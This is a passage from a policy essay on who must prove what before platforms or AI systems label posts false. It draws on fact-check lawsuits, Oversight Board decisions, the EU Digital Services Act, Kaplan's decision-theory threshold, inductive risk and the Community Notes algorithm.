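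The judge's approach shows how *Hepps* works when the labeller is the defendant. As the plaintiff, Owens had to plead facts suggesting that the fact-check was false, which in practice meant defending her original post. The rule that the complaining party must prove falsity therefore put the burden back on the speaker, rather than requiring Lead Stories to prove her wrong.

The speaker also lost a longer dispute. Children's Health Defense, a group founded by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., sued Meta and two fact-checking organisations in 2020, partly over warning labels on its posts about vaccines. One defendant was the Poynter Institute, which owns PolitiFact. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in August 2024, PolitiFact reported. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025 and gave no reason, according to Sherman (2025), also writing for PolitiFact. Such a refusal is not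 a ruling that the labels were accurate or lawful.

In 2019 the German magazine Tichys Einblick reported on an open letter in which "500 scientists" denied that there was a climate emergency. The fact-checking organisation Correctiv objected that some signatories were not scientists and that some of the letter's claims were wrong. When people shared the article on Facebook, a notice appeared with it that described claims as "partly false". The magazine sued under unfair competition law. A court in Mannheim refused an injunction, but the Higher Regional Court in Karlsruhe reversed that decision in May 2020. It held that an ordinary Facebook user would think Correctiv had found fault with the magazine's reporting, when the criticism was mostly of the letter. The judges said they were not deciding whether fact-checks on Facebook were lawful in general.

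Stossel made much the same complaint about the fire video, saying that a label had tied him to a claim he hadn't made. The courts applied different laws, and the German magazine wanted an order to stop the label, while Stossel sued for defamation. DeMarchi also considered the label together with the article behind it, whereas the Karlsruhe judges focused on what a user would understand from the notice in the feed. The German approach seems closer to how people use Facebook, since many never open the article.

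### Opinion in court, fact on the platform

Facebook told its users that fact-checkers would "review content, check its facts, and rate its accuracy", but in court Facebook and the fact-checkers argued that the ratings were opinion. Stossel's lawyers pointed out this inconsistency and wrote that he would not have sued if the defendants had told the public that the ratings were opinion.

The two descriptions can be partly consistent, because "opinion" has a special meaning in American libel law. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to create a separate privilege for opinions. When a media organisation is sued over a matter of public concern, the test is whether the statement can be proved false. A judgement that a video leaves out important context may be well informed yet impossible to prove or disprove.

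DeMarchi's reasoning is therefore persuasive for the "Missing Context" label. It is less persuasive for "Partly False", which Facebook told readers meant that the video had "some factual inaccuracies". People can usually check whether a video contains a factual error. The judge herself wrote that the linked article identified false statements or inaccuracies in the video, which sounds like a finding of fact. She could have dismissed that part of the case simply because Stossel had not identified any error in the article.

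The ruling makes it harder for platforms to justify penalties. If nobody can prove a verdict true or false, it cannot meet a burden of proof, and a platform that hides a post because of it is acting on an opinion. A private company may be entitled to do so, but it should then tell users that it demotes posts its reviewers disagree with. Facebook's public explanation was very different. A platform that wants users to treat its labels as fact should be ready to defend them as fact, at least in its own appeals process.

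A speaker who disputed a fact-check label on Facebook had to persuade the same organisation that had applied it. In November 2021 the British Medical Journal published a whistleblower's allegations about poor practice at three sites of Pfizer's vaccine trial. Lead Stories labelled the article "Missing Context", and readers had trouble sharing it. The journal wrote an open letter to Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg, but the reply came from Lead Stories. The digital rights group EFF accepted that Facebook might hire outside fact-checkers but argued that it could not hand over appeals as well, because Facebook itself restricted the posts.

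In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court considered a false statement by ChatGPT that a radio host, Mark Walters, had been accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT carried warnings that it could make mistakes and the journalist using it had reason not to take its answer as fact. Walters had also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault. The case was about an invented accusation, so it does not settle whether a company is liable when its AI system wrongly calls somebody's claim false. A company could use the same defence there, but it would be relying on warnings that the answer might be wrong while offering the product as a way to find out what is true.

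### What a platform must show before it removes a post

Meta set up the Oversight Board, a body of outside experts, to review decisions on Facebook and Instagram. The board's first ruling on misinformation, *Claimed COVID cure* (2021), put the burden of justification on the platform.

In October 2020 a user posted a video in a French Facebook group with more than 500,000 members. In the post, the user attacked the French medicines agency for refusing to authorise hydroxychloroquine with azithromycin as a treatment for COVID-19. The user described this combination, which the microbiologist Didier Raoult promoted, as a cure that was saving lives elsewhere, and asked what society had to lose by letting doctors prescribe a "harmless drug". About 50,000 people saw the post before Facebook removed it under a rule against misinformation that contributed to a risk of imminent physical harm. The company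 argued that the World Health Organization knew of no cure, and that people who believed in one might ignore health advice or medicate themselves.

The Board ordered Facebook to restore the post because the company had not shown that this particular post threatened imminent harm. Facebook's reasoning appeared to treat every false claim about a cure as dangerous, while the Board considered the circumstances. The drugs required a prescription in France, and the user was asking the government to change its policy, not telling readers to take anything.

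The Board then applied a test from international human rights law, under which whoever restricts speech must justify doing so. The rule must be clear, it must have a legitimate aim, and the restriction must be necessary. To show necessity, Facebook had to establish three things:

- It could not protect public health without restricting speech.
- It had chosen the least intrusive restriction available.
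- The restriction would actually help.

Facebook's aim was legitimate, but the Board found the rule too vague, partly because it did not define "misinformation". When the Board asked why Facebook had not used a milder measure, Facebook answered that removal was its only measure for imminent harm, but did not defend that policy.

The decision supports the second position only in part. Facebook had to prove harm and necessity, but the Board did not rule on whether the claim about a cure was false. It said it did not need to decide when the word "misinformation" applied, or how to separate fact from opinion in such a post. So the burden came from the severity of the action. The Board would have accepted a label marking the claim as disputed and linking to official advice, but it is not clear how much evidence it would have wanted for that label.

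In *Removal of COVID-19 misinformation* (2023), the Oversight Board came closer to asking for proof of falsity than it had two years earlier. It let Meta continue removing about 80 claims during the global emergency, but told the company to explain why it considered each claim false and how the claim could lead to physical harm. The Board also recommended more opportunities to appeal fact-checkers' labels, with someone other than the original fact-checker deciding each appeal.

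### The European duty to give reasons

European Union law makes part of this a legal duty. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, which has applied to platforms generally since February 2024, requires a platform to give a "statement of reasons" when it restricts a user's post or account because the content is illegal or breaks the platform's rules. The duty covers removal, demotion, suspension and the loss of payments. The platform must state the facts it relied on, the law or rule involved, whether it used automation, and how the user can challenge the decision. The explanation must be specific enough for the user to challenge the decision effectively.

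A platform whose automated moderator demotes a post must tell the author why, which resembles what courts call a burden of production. But the platform only has to explain why the post breaks its rules, which may not require explaining why the claim is false. If the rules forbid contradicting official health advice, the platform can cite the advice and the post without offering evidence that the advice is correct.

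The article also applies only to restrictions, so it seems not to cover a note that appears under a post without reducing its reach, or a chatbot's answer to a user who asks whether the post is true. An AI system can therefore tell many people that a claim is false without the speaker being entitled to a reason under this provision.

### When a platform loses by default

The same Act lets users take a dispute to an independent body outside the courts. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about several large platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. When it accepts a case, it asks the platform for the content. If the content has not arrived within 30 days, the Centre may choose to make a "default decision" in the user's favour, according to its *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026. Its decisions do not bind the platform.

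This is a burden of production with a real penalty, and it is easy to defend when users want their own posts back. The platform took the post down, should know why, and is the only party that can supply the missing evidence. The user should not lose because the platform sends nothing. Ruling for the user by default also favours speech.

But the same rule applies when a user complains that a platform has left somebody else's post up. Suppose a user reports a stranger's post about a hospital's death rate as misinformation, and the platform leaves the post up but doesn't send it to the Centre. The Centre may rule for the user, and therefore against the post, even if nobody there has read it. The burden still falls on the platform, but the post's author stands to lose, although they did nothing to cause the default and may not know about the dispute.

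In these cases the Centre may instead open the link the user supplied and judge the post for itself. Even so, about 1,100 of its default decisions in that year concerned posts that platforms had left up, under rules on misinformation, hate speech and other matters. The harm is limited because a platform can ignore the decision. If such rulings ever became binding, a post could come down without anyone having shown anything wrong with it. The Centre could avoid this by issuing default decisions only to users who want their own content or accounts restored, and by closing a complaint about someone else's post when it cannot see the post.

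### Acting before the proof is ready

The most serious objection to the second position is that falsehoods spread while the labeller gathers proof. The American lawsuits give some idea of the delay. Lead Stories published its check of Owens's post three days after she wrote it, and USA Today took two days to check another. Stossel heard about his first label three days after posting his video. He told the court that the video had received nearly 1.2 million views when he posted it and almost none after the label. If so, most viewers saw the video before it was labelled.

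A simple calculation with invented figures shows why a delay of two days matters. Suppose that the rate at which people view a post halves every six hours. After *t* hours, the share of its eventual audience that has already seen it is:

1 − 2^(−*t*/6)

After 48 hours, 1 − 2^(−8), or about 99.6%, of readers have already seen the claim. A labeller who needs two days to prove a fast-moving rumour false will therefore reach roughly one reader in 250. Some posts last much longer, and a finished check can help when the same claim circulates again.

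Defenders reply that a platform can use milder measures in the meantime. In *Claimed COVID cure*, the Oversight Board suggested warning labels, limits on sharing and, possibly, showing the post to fewer people, all with a right of appeal. The Board repeated its advice about less intrusive measures in a later Brazilian case about lockdowns, where it agreed with Facebook's decision to leave a post up.

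Some of these measures are harsher than others. If the platform in the example cuts a post's reach by 80% while it investigates, and the claim turns out to be true, the speaker has lost about 80% of the audience. Lifting the restriction after two days will not bring those readers back, because interest in the post has faded. If 70 of every 100 posts treated this way are false, and all are equally popular, the platform prevents three views of true posts for every seven views of false ones. It may decide that this is worthwhile when lives are at risk, but it should not describe the measure as neutral, because the speaker suffers most of the effect of a "false" verdict before anyone has proved the claim false.

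A labeller needs only a reasonable search to show that a notice saying nobody has yet confirmed a claim is accurate. The notice leaves the post in place and gives readers a reason for caution. An AI system could add it within minutes and update it as evidence appeared. AI also makes it easier to gather evidence against a claim, which weakens the complaint that labellers could never keep up if they had the burden of proof. AI cannot find evidence that does not yet exist, so the notice may have to stay on the newest claims for some time.

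Some claims will never get past the "unsupported" stage. Stevens's example of malicious gossip about events long ago is one, because there may be no evidence left to find. Under the second position, a labeller can keep calling the gossip unsupported but can never call it false, even if it is. The person it harms may reasonably feel that this is not enough.

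## The case for a standard that rises with the harm of a mistake

The first two positions are about which side must prove its case. The third is about how strong the proof must be, and its supporters say that depends on what the labeller will do with the verdict. A platform may well have enough evidence to add a note to a post but too little to delete it.

### Working out the threshold

The American law professor John Kaplan gave this idea a formula in 1968, when he asked how sure a jury should be before it convicts. The same reasoning works for labels. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is false, *W* the harm that a wrong label would do, and *M* the harm that a missed falsehood would do. If the labeller marks the claim false, the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*W*, because there is a chance of 1 − *p* that the claim is true. If the labeller leaves it alone, the expected harm is *pM*. Labelling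 therefore does less expected harm when

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*W*

Adding *pW* to both sides gives *p*(*W* + *M*) > *W*, and so

*p* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *M*)

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”* gives Kaplan's own version as P > 1/(1 + Dg/Di), where Dg is the "disutility" of acquitting a guilty person and Di is that of convicting an innocent one, so the two formulas are the same. Koppl (2018) restates the rule in words, saying to convict if and only if the expected harm of acquitting exceeds the expected benefit.

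The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that later theorists used the formula to make sense of the ordinary legal standards. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 0.9. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 0.5. Some theorists also wanted to count the benefits of correct decisions. A labeller can do this by treating *W* as the difference in value between labelling a true claim and leaving it alone, and *M* as the difference in value between leaving a false claim alone and labelling it.

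The costs in this table are invented, and only their ratio matters.

| Action | Harm of a wrong label : harm of a missed falsehood | Probability of falsity needed | Probability needed if a missed falsehood becomes ten times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context note | 1 : 1 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| "False" label with demotion | 4 : 1 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Removal | 19 : 1 | 0.95 | 0.66 |

Given these harms, a platform that is 85% sure a claim is false may label and demote the post but not remove it. In an emergency that makes missing a falsehood ten times as harmful, 85% is more than enough for removal.

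The other two figures in the last column look odd. At 0.29, a platform could label a claim "false" when it thinks the claim is 71% likely to be true. Although acting on a small chance of disaster can be sensible, as when people leave a building for what is probably a false alarm, the platform would be telling readers something it does not believe.

The table also compares each action only with doing nothing, when the platform could usually do something milder. Suppose that a false claim does 1 unit of harm, that a note would prevent half of it, and that a note on a true claim does half a unit of harm. Removing the post instead prevents another 0.5 units of harm if the claim is false, but does another 18.5 units if it is true. The threshold for removal is then 18.5 ÷ (18.5 + 0.5), or about 0.97 instead of 0.95. In the emergency it is about 0.79 instead of 0.66. A platform therefore has to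 be more certain before it uses a harsh measure if it has a good mild one. This is a reason to require platforms to choose the least intrusive measure that works, the human rights rule that the Oversight Board applied to the French hydroxychloroquine post.

### Eighty claims about COVID-19

Meta's pandemic rules show how a company can tie its actions to harm without using numbers. Before 2020, the company removed misinformation only when a local partner warned that a post could contribute to imminent physical harm. Nick Clegg (2022), in *Meta Asks Oversight Board to Advise on COVID-19 Misinformation Policies*, explained that in January 2020 the company began removing whole categories of false claims worldwide.

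The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion 2022-01, Removal of COVID-19 misinformation* (2023) sets out the rules in detail. Meta removed a claim if it met three conditions:

- There was a public health emergency.
- The claim was false.
- The claim was likely to contribute directly to a risk of imminent physical harm.

The list had about 80 claims, including that the virus did not exist, that 5G networks spread it, that certain cures were guaranteed, and that hospitals were killing patients to sell their organs. Some entries were narrow, but others were broad, such as the claim that social distancing does not help to prevent the spread of COVID-19. Meta exempted jokes, questions, personal experiences and political statements such as "COVID mandates don't work."

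Claims that did not qualify for removal could go to fact-checkers, and the consequences depended on the rating. Meta hid a post rated "False" or "Altered" behind a warning screen, pushed it well down people's feeds and gave the account a strike. It pushed a "Partly false" post just as far down but did not hide it, and it pushed a "Missing context" post down less.

This resembles the cost formula, but although the rules reserved removal for the most dangerous claims, they did not require Meta to be any surer that a claim was false before removing it than before labelling it. Meta relied on public health authorities, such as WHO and the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, to judge both whether a claim was false and whether it was harmful. Meta usually spotted the claims itself and asked an authority about them. In one exchange that the Oversight Board read, Meta asked whether it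 was false that COVID-19 vaccines cause heart attacks. The authority replied with sources and analysis that there was "no evidence" that they did, and also mentioned reported cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, especially in young males.

An authority that monitors side effects may have had good grounds for this answer, since evidence of heart attacks ought to appear in its records. But WHO used the same wording, "no evidence", about salt water, and a platform cannot tell from it whether the claim is 60% or 99% likely to be false. Under a rising standard, Meta would have had to ask how likely the claim was to be false.

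Before it let these removals continue in April 2023, the Board considered milder measures, but fact-checkers never reached most of the posts in their queue, and nobody could predict how much a demotion would reduce a post's audience. The Board accepted that in the first months Meta could not consult widely and had to rely on a single authority's word. It also said that exceptional measures must be temporary. Besides appeals to a different fact-checker, it asked for several safeguards:

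- Meta should reassess every claim on the list at regular, published intervals, such as every three or six months.
- It should consult a wider range of experts, including dissenting scientists, and let outsiders challenge an entry.
- It should explain that "false" meant false on the best evidence available at the last review, and keep a public log of changes.

Meta had already changed at least two entries on the list, one about the origin of the virus and one about its death rate. When the Board asked whether it had re-evaluated the rest, Meta answered that it had no information to suggest that any of them had stopped being false or dangerous, but it had not asked the health authorities again. A claim therefore stayed on the list until someone produced a reason to remove it. This shifted the burden of proof to the speakers, although no one had decided that it should, and regular reviews would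 have shifted it back to Meta.

WHO ended the emergency on 5 May 2023, about two weeks after the Board published its opinion. Meta replied in a June update to *Oversight Board Selects a PAO on the Removal of COVID-19 Misinformation*. It stopped applying the COVID-19 rules worldwide and said it would remove the claims they covered only in countries that still had a declared emergency, and only when it became aware of a particular post. It also dropped the review of the 80 claims, because the Board had recommended it on the assumption that the emergency would continue.

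Meta also refused to send appeals to a second fact-checker, saying that fact-checkers were scarce and should spend their time on viral posts. It said that when two fact-checkers happened to rate the same post, it applied the milder rating.

Ending the removals fits the formula, because missed falsehoods do less harm once an emergency is over. But the end of the emergency changed only that harm, *M*, and not *p*, the probability that each claim was false. Meta had removed millions of posts under the list, and it gave up the one exercise that would have shown how many of the 80 entries belonged on it.

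### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science had argued about the same problem before Kaplan wrote. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, we would want much better evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner saw the same kind of choice in statistics, where a researcher who uses the common 5% significance level has decided what risk of error to accept.

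Philosophers now call this risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Heather Douglas revived the argument around 2000. She wrote that scientists should weigh the social and ethical consequences of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly" (quoted in the philosophy paper *Inductive Risk*).

The best-known reply is that the harm of a mistake depends on what people do with a hypothesis. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, imagined a laboratory that tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no active virus. The result might make people confident enough to inoculate pet monkeys with the batch, but not children. The hypothesis that the batch is free of active virus is the same in both cases and doesn't specify who will be inoculated, so it makes no sense to ask how harmful it would be to accept it by mistake until somebody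 says what they plan to do. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave others to act on the figure.

Rudner anticipated this objection. He argued that anyone who reports that a hypothesis is 80% probable accepts another hypothesis, that 80% is the right figure, and that this also takes a judgement about how much evidence is enough. He seems partly right. Someone who estimates a probability has to decide which studies to trust and when to stop looking, and will take more care if lives depend on it. But reporting "about 80%" still commits the author to less than saying "false" does, and it lets each user apply their own threshold.

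Jeffrey's argument is more persuasive for public labels than it was for laboratories, because a single verdict can lead to a note, a demotion, an account penalty and an answer in a chat, each of which does a different amount of harm if the verdict is wrong. Facebook did divide the work, with fact-checkers rating posts and Meta choosing the consequences. But the fact-checkers passed on only a rating, with no measure of how certain they were. Meta could not tell a claim they had barely managed to refute from a plainly absurd one, so it could not require more certainty before taking harsher action. An AI system could pass on a probability instead, but it would be useful only if the system were well calibrated.

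Separating statements from actions also deals with the odd result in the table. In an emergency, a 29% chance that a claim is false might justify adding a warning, but it never justifies writing "false". A platform could keep a single high standard for that word and weigh the harm of possible mistakes when deciding whether to warn, demote or remove. If it removed a dangerous post that was only 70% likely to be false, it could tell the speaker that the post was dangerous and give that estimate.

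*Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) raises the related question of whether high stakes should change how much evidence an AI system needs or directly change its degree of belief. The paper leans towards changing the evidence needed, which is surely right for a labeller. The danger of a claim is already part of *M*, so a system that also rated dangerous claims as more likely to be false would count the danger twice.

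The decision still depends on values. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) leaves open whether philosophers have settled their dispute about values in science, but holds that nobody can choose between policies under uncertainty without relying on values. A platform deciding whether to remove a post is making such a choice, even if Jeffrey was right about scientists.

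### The Blue Bus and the suspicious account

The cost formula works with any probability, wherever it came from. That is a weakness if evidence about a group is not proof, as the prison-yard puzzle suggests. Laurence Tribe described another well-known example in 1971. A bus runs down Mrs Brown, who is colour-blind, and there are no other witnesses. The Blue Bus company owns 80% of the buses in town and Red Bus owns the rest, so the probability that a blue bus hit her is 80%, well above the 50% that a civil court requires. Yet most people feel that she should not win on this figure alone. The example is partly based on a real case from 1945, *Smith v. Rapid Transit*.

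Suppose an automated moderator has learned that 96% of past posts from a certain type of account were false. These accounts might be new, post many times a day and link to the same few websites. One of them posts a claim about a water company. The software calculates a 96% chance that the claim is false, which passes the 95% threshold, and removes the post, although no person or software has examined what it says about the company.

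The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several explanations of what is wrong with such "naked statistical evidence", and most of them apply more strongly to the moderator than to the bus case. One is that the evidence is suspiciously thin. Mrs Brown may have had no way to get more, but the moderator can read the post and could search for reports about the water company.

Relying on statistics alone can also weaken the incentive to take care. If courts relied on market share, Blue Bus would pay for every unwitnessed accident, including those that Red Bus caused, and safer driving would not help it. If an AI system judged posts by account type, a speaker with a suspicious type of account would lose every post, true or false, and would gain nothing by checking facts first.

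The choice of group is also arbitrary. The same account might belong to a retired water engineer, and 90% of what retired engineers post about water might be true. Statisticians call this the reference class problem, and there is no agreed rule for choosing the group.

The theorists who dismiss such unease as a bias point out that eyewitnesses make many mistakes and courts believe them anyway. All evidence also depends on groups to some extent. For example, a labeller who trusts a hospital's statement because hospitals are usually accurate relies on a track record. This is a fair point, and it suggests using group statistics to set a starting probability and then examining the claim itself.

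A single search takes almost no effort and can greatly change the probability that a claim is false. A 96% chance of falsity is odds of 24 to 1. Suppose the moderator searches and finds a local news report confirming the claim, and such a report is 50 times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds of falsity fall to 24 to 50, or a probability of about 32%. The original 96% accounted for such reports only on average across all the posts.

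In *Trial by Mathematics*, Tribe argued that mathematical methods would conflict too much with other values to be in general use, even if they made trials more accurate. People might accept fairly readily that a platform had misjudged their post, but they have a stronger complaint if it judged them by the people they associate with.

This problem arose in Meta's fact-checking queue, where software picked out posts that were likely to be misinformation. Meta could show these posts lower in people's feeds while they waited for a fact-checker, especially if they were going viral. Meta told the Oversight Board that fact-checkers never reviewed the overwhelming majority of them. It also said, without giving evidence, that most of the posts were not false. If it was right, a typical post in the queue would have failed even the 0.5 threshold, and users had no way to appeal against a demotion. A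 temporary demotion is a mild penalty and may be worth imposing on a viral post during an emergency, but as a general practice it is hard to defend under any plausible estimate of the harm each kind of mistake does.

### Who decides what a mistake costs

A labeller who may choose the values of *W* (the harm of a wrong label) and *M* (the harm of a missed falsehood) can justify almost any threshold. If a platform decides that a wrongful removal is only four times as bad as a missed falsehood, rather than nineteen times, it may remove posts when the probability that they are false is 0.8 rather than 0.95. The platform is also a poor judge of these harms, because the speaker suffers most of the harm of a wrong label, while a missed falsehood may bring the platform bad publicity.

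AI developers admit that setting the right threshold requires a value judgement. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026), a study of cheap automated moderation, calls it "a contested value judgment, not an engineering constant". Developers often make that judgement during training. *FactGuard* (2026) describes a misleading-video detector whose designers can adjust the penalty for each kind of error. When they penalised false alarms more heavily, a larger share of its "fake" verdicts was correct, but it caught slightly fewer fakes.

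Even buying a finished model can settle the matter. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compares AI moderators for harmful content by their expected cost:

*R* = (1 − *π*) × false-alarm rate + *πλ* × miss rate

Here *π* is the share of posts that are harmful, and *λ* is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. With misses weighted by *λ*, one model had the lowest total error in most conditions, another when harmful posts were rare, and a third only when harmful posts were common and a miss was much worse than a false alarm.

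Suppose 5% of posts are harmful. A cautious model wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts and misses 40% of harmful ones, while an eager model wrongly flags 10% and misses 10%. If each error counts as one unit of harm, the cautious model causes about 0.03 units per post and the eager one 0.10. If a miss counts as ten units and a wrong flag still counts as one, the figures are about 0.21 and 0.15, so the eager model does less harm. A company that picks the eager model has therefore judged how bad each error is, even if no one there discussed it.

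The objection is a good reason to make labellers publish their ratios, but not to abandon the formula. If a labeller publishes a ratio of 4 to 1, speakers can at least argue with it. A labeller with a fixed threshold of 0.5 also weighs the two mistakes, by treating them as equally bad. Rudner thought that scientists who ignored such judgements would still make them, but "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly".

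### Emergencies on both sides of the scale

In the worked example, an emergency lowers the threshold for removal from 0.95 to 0.66, so up to about a third of the removed claims could be true. Governments and platforms can benefit from emergencies. Evidence is also usually scarcest at the start of an emergency, which makes estimates of *p* least reliable then.

But the example raised only one of the two costs. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) points out that the high stakes of criminal trials, which people often cite to defend a high standard, also make it worse to acquit a guilty person. If both costs grow by the same factor, the threshold does not change. An epidemic makes false cures more dangerous, but it also makes deleting a true warning about a contaminated medicine more dangerous. If both mistakes become ten times worse, the ratio for removal is 190 to 10 and the threshold is still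 0.95. If a wrongful removal becomes five times worse and a missed falsehood ten times worse, the threshold falls to about 0.90.

A platform that wants a lower standard in an emergency should therefore have to show that the harm from missed falsehoods has grown more than the harm from wrong labels. That is plausible for a post that tells people to drink bleach, because removing it would harm hardly anyone. It is much less plausible for claims about where the virus came from or how many people it kills, because an official mistake could mislead everybody. The tenfold increase applies to particular claims, and declaring an emergency does not establish it for a whole list.

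### Fixed and variable standards

Courts mostly use a few fixed standards, and theorists disagree about whether they should. Kaplow thinks the usual standards rest on very little argument, and that a 50% threshold appeals to people largely because it is an obvious number. He compares courts with surgeons, who would weigh how much an operation helps patients who need it against how much it harms those who don't, rather than operate whenever a disease is more likely than not.

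Kaplow also considers how a standard of proof affects what people do before any case arises. A low standard deters more harmful acts but also chills more harmless ones. For labels, *W* should therefore include the true posts that people never write because they fear a label, and *M* should include the lies that people tell because they expect to get away with them. Both effects are real, but a moderator has no practical way to estimate them for each post.

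Kaplan's standard was the most flexible. He wrote that the probability of guilt needed to convict would vary with the crime and even with the defendant. The teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out that he was inconsistent. He approved of hiding a defendant's criminal record from jurors, although the record affects the harm of a wrongful acquittal, but objected to hiding a mandatory minimum sentence, which affects the harm of a wrongful conviction. His hesitation about criminal records is understandable, because once the standard depends on the person, jurors can convict someone they dislike on weaker evidence. A moderator who reassessed the harms for each post could likewise rule against an unpopular speaker on weaker evidence and justify the decision as a calculation of harm.

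Meta's experience shows that the formula is hard to apply in practice. The harm done by a false claim about vaccines depended heavily on the country. In its request to the Board, Meta wrote that 80% of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with 13% in low-income countries. Under the formula, the threshold would differ between countries, but Meta insisted on one worldwide policy, arguing that separate national rules would confuse users and lead to more mistakes. The Board complained that this insistence had frustrated its attempt to find a balance, but acknowledged that Meta's worries might be justified.

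The sensible compromise is to publish a small number of tiers, with one standard of proof for each action and a temporary one for specified claims in an emergency. The standard will be slightly wrong for some posts, as it is for some defendants in court. But speakers will know the rule in advance, and two people who post the same claim will be treated the same way.

Software can apply a tier more uniformly than thousands of human moderators can, but only if its probabilities are equally reliable everywhere. Suppose that when a system assigns a 95% probability that a claim is false, it is right 95% of the time in English but only 80% of the time in Urdu. A rule that removes posts at 95% would look the same for everyone, but 20% of the Urdu posts it removed would be removed by mistake, compared with 5% of the English posts.

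## The case for relying on official bodies or on agreement between opposed raters

The first three positions require the labeller to weigh evidence. People who take the fourth think platforms and AI systems should leave this to somebody else. A technology company has no special knowledge of vaccines or prisons, and it earns money from what people read. Meta writes in *Community Notes*, a help page updated in September 2026, that "we don’t think we should be the arbiters of truth."

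On this view, a labeller meets its burden of proof by showing that a trusted procedure has reached a result, such as a health agency rejecting the claim or users who normally disagree endorsing a correction. The labeller does not have to show that the agency or the users were right. People trust the agency for its expertise and the opposed users because no single side controls them.

### Deferring to official bodies

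A medicines agency has trial data and side-effect reports that a moderator or language model will never have, and staff who can interpret them. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* noted in March 2026 that Meta still consults independent experts when it removes posts.

Deference also makes verdicts more consistent and predictable. Two AI systems that follow the same guidance should give the same answer, whereas two that each weigh the evidence may not. Official guidance is usually public and dated, so speakers can find out before they post what a platform will treat as false. Speakers who think the guidance is wrong also know which body to challenge.

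But agencies are often slow. On the first day of a rumour there may be no guidance, so a labeller who defers to an agency can only abstain. Outdated guidance causes more trouble, because the labeller will keep applying it until the agency changes it. Meta's list of 80 pandemic claims had this weakness, and platforms labelled some claims false on official advice while the science was still unsettled.

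Authorities can also disagree. If two countries' medicines agencies give different advice about a vaccine for young adults, a platform with one worldwide rule has to choose between them, which is hard to do without judging the evidence. If it follows each country's own agency, it may label the same post false in one country but not in the other. Deferring to "expert consensus" raises a similar problem, since the labeller must decide who counts as an expert and how many dissenters it takes to break a consensus.

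An authority's expertise also has limits. Epidemiologists can estimate how much closing schools slows an epidemic, but deciding whether that justifies the harm to children also requires knowledge of education and depends partly on values.

Deferring to an official body is hardest to defend when that body is a party to the dispute, because a labeller who always defers lets it judge accusations against itself. The French hydroxychloroquine post was an attack on the medicines agency, and in Singapore the ministry responsible for prisons decided that The Online Citizen's report about executions was false.

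A subtler problem is that official bodies have their own burdens of proof. A regulator that refuses to authorise a drug has usually found that the manufacturer did not prove it safe and effective. That finding justifies labelling the claim that the drug works "unsupported", but not "false". A labeller who defers to an authority should therefore report what it found and when. "The French agency has not authorised this treatment" is accurate whether or not the treatment works, and an AI assistant has enough space to say it.

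### How Community Notes works

Community Notes, which began in January 2021 as a pilot on Twitter (now X), relies on agreement between people who usually disagree. Volunteer contributors propose short notes on posts they think are misleading, and other contributors rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". A note appears publicly only if raters with different viewpoints find it helpful.

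The algorithm counts these ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and predicts each one with the formula

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the overall mean. The rater's term, *i*ᵤ, is high for someone who calls most notes helpful. The note's term, *i*ₙ, measures how helpful people find the note after accounting for the other terms. *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note. When *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ have the same sign, their product is positive and the formula predicts a higher rating.

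The algorithm chooses all these numbers together so that the predictions come as close as possible to the real ratings, without being given any labels for who is on the left or the right. People who regularly rate alike end up with similar viewpoint numbers. According to Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), the viewpoint number on X closely follows political ideology. A technical expert told the Oversight Board that in another country it might instead separate the fans of a particular soccer star from everyone else.

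X's documentation gives 0.40 as the basic threshold for *i*ₙ. The live system combines several versions of the model and adds other conditions, so no fixed number of votes guarantees that a note will appear.

Suppose that 90 left-leaning and 10 right-leaning people rate two notes. For simplicity, assume that the general mean is 0.40, that all raters are equally generous (so *i*ᵤ is zero), and that viewpoints are −1 for left-leaning raters and +1 for right-leaning raters.

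| | Left raters who say "helpful" | Right raters who say "helpful" | All raters | Note's own term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 81 of 90 (90%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 89% | 0.45 |
| Note B | 90 of 90 (100%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 93% | 0.25 |

For Note A, the formula has to match an average rating of 0.90 on the left and 0.80 on the right:

0.90 = 0.40 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ

0.80 = 0.40 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ

Adding the two lines and halving gives Note A *i*ₙ = 0.85 − 0.40 = 0.45, which is above the threshold. The same steps give Note B *i*ₙ = 0.65 − 0.40 = 0.25, which is below it, and a viewpoint of −0.35, which accounts for its popularity on the left. Only Note A appears, even though Note B would win a simple vote.

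The real algorithm also pulls every note's term towards zero, most strongly when the note has few ratings. Suppose this has the same effect as adding two raters who find the note exactly average. If the two groups were equal in size, Note A's 0.45 would fall to about 0.44 with 100 ratings and about 0.38 with ten, so with ten ratings the note would stay hidden.

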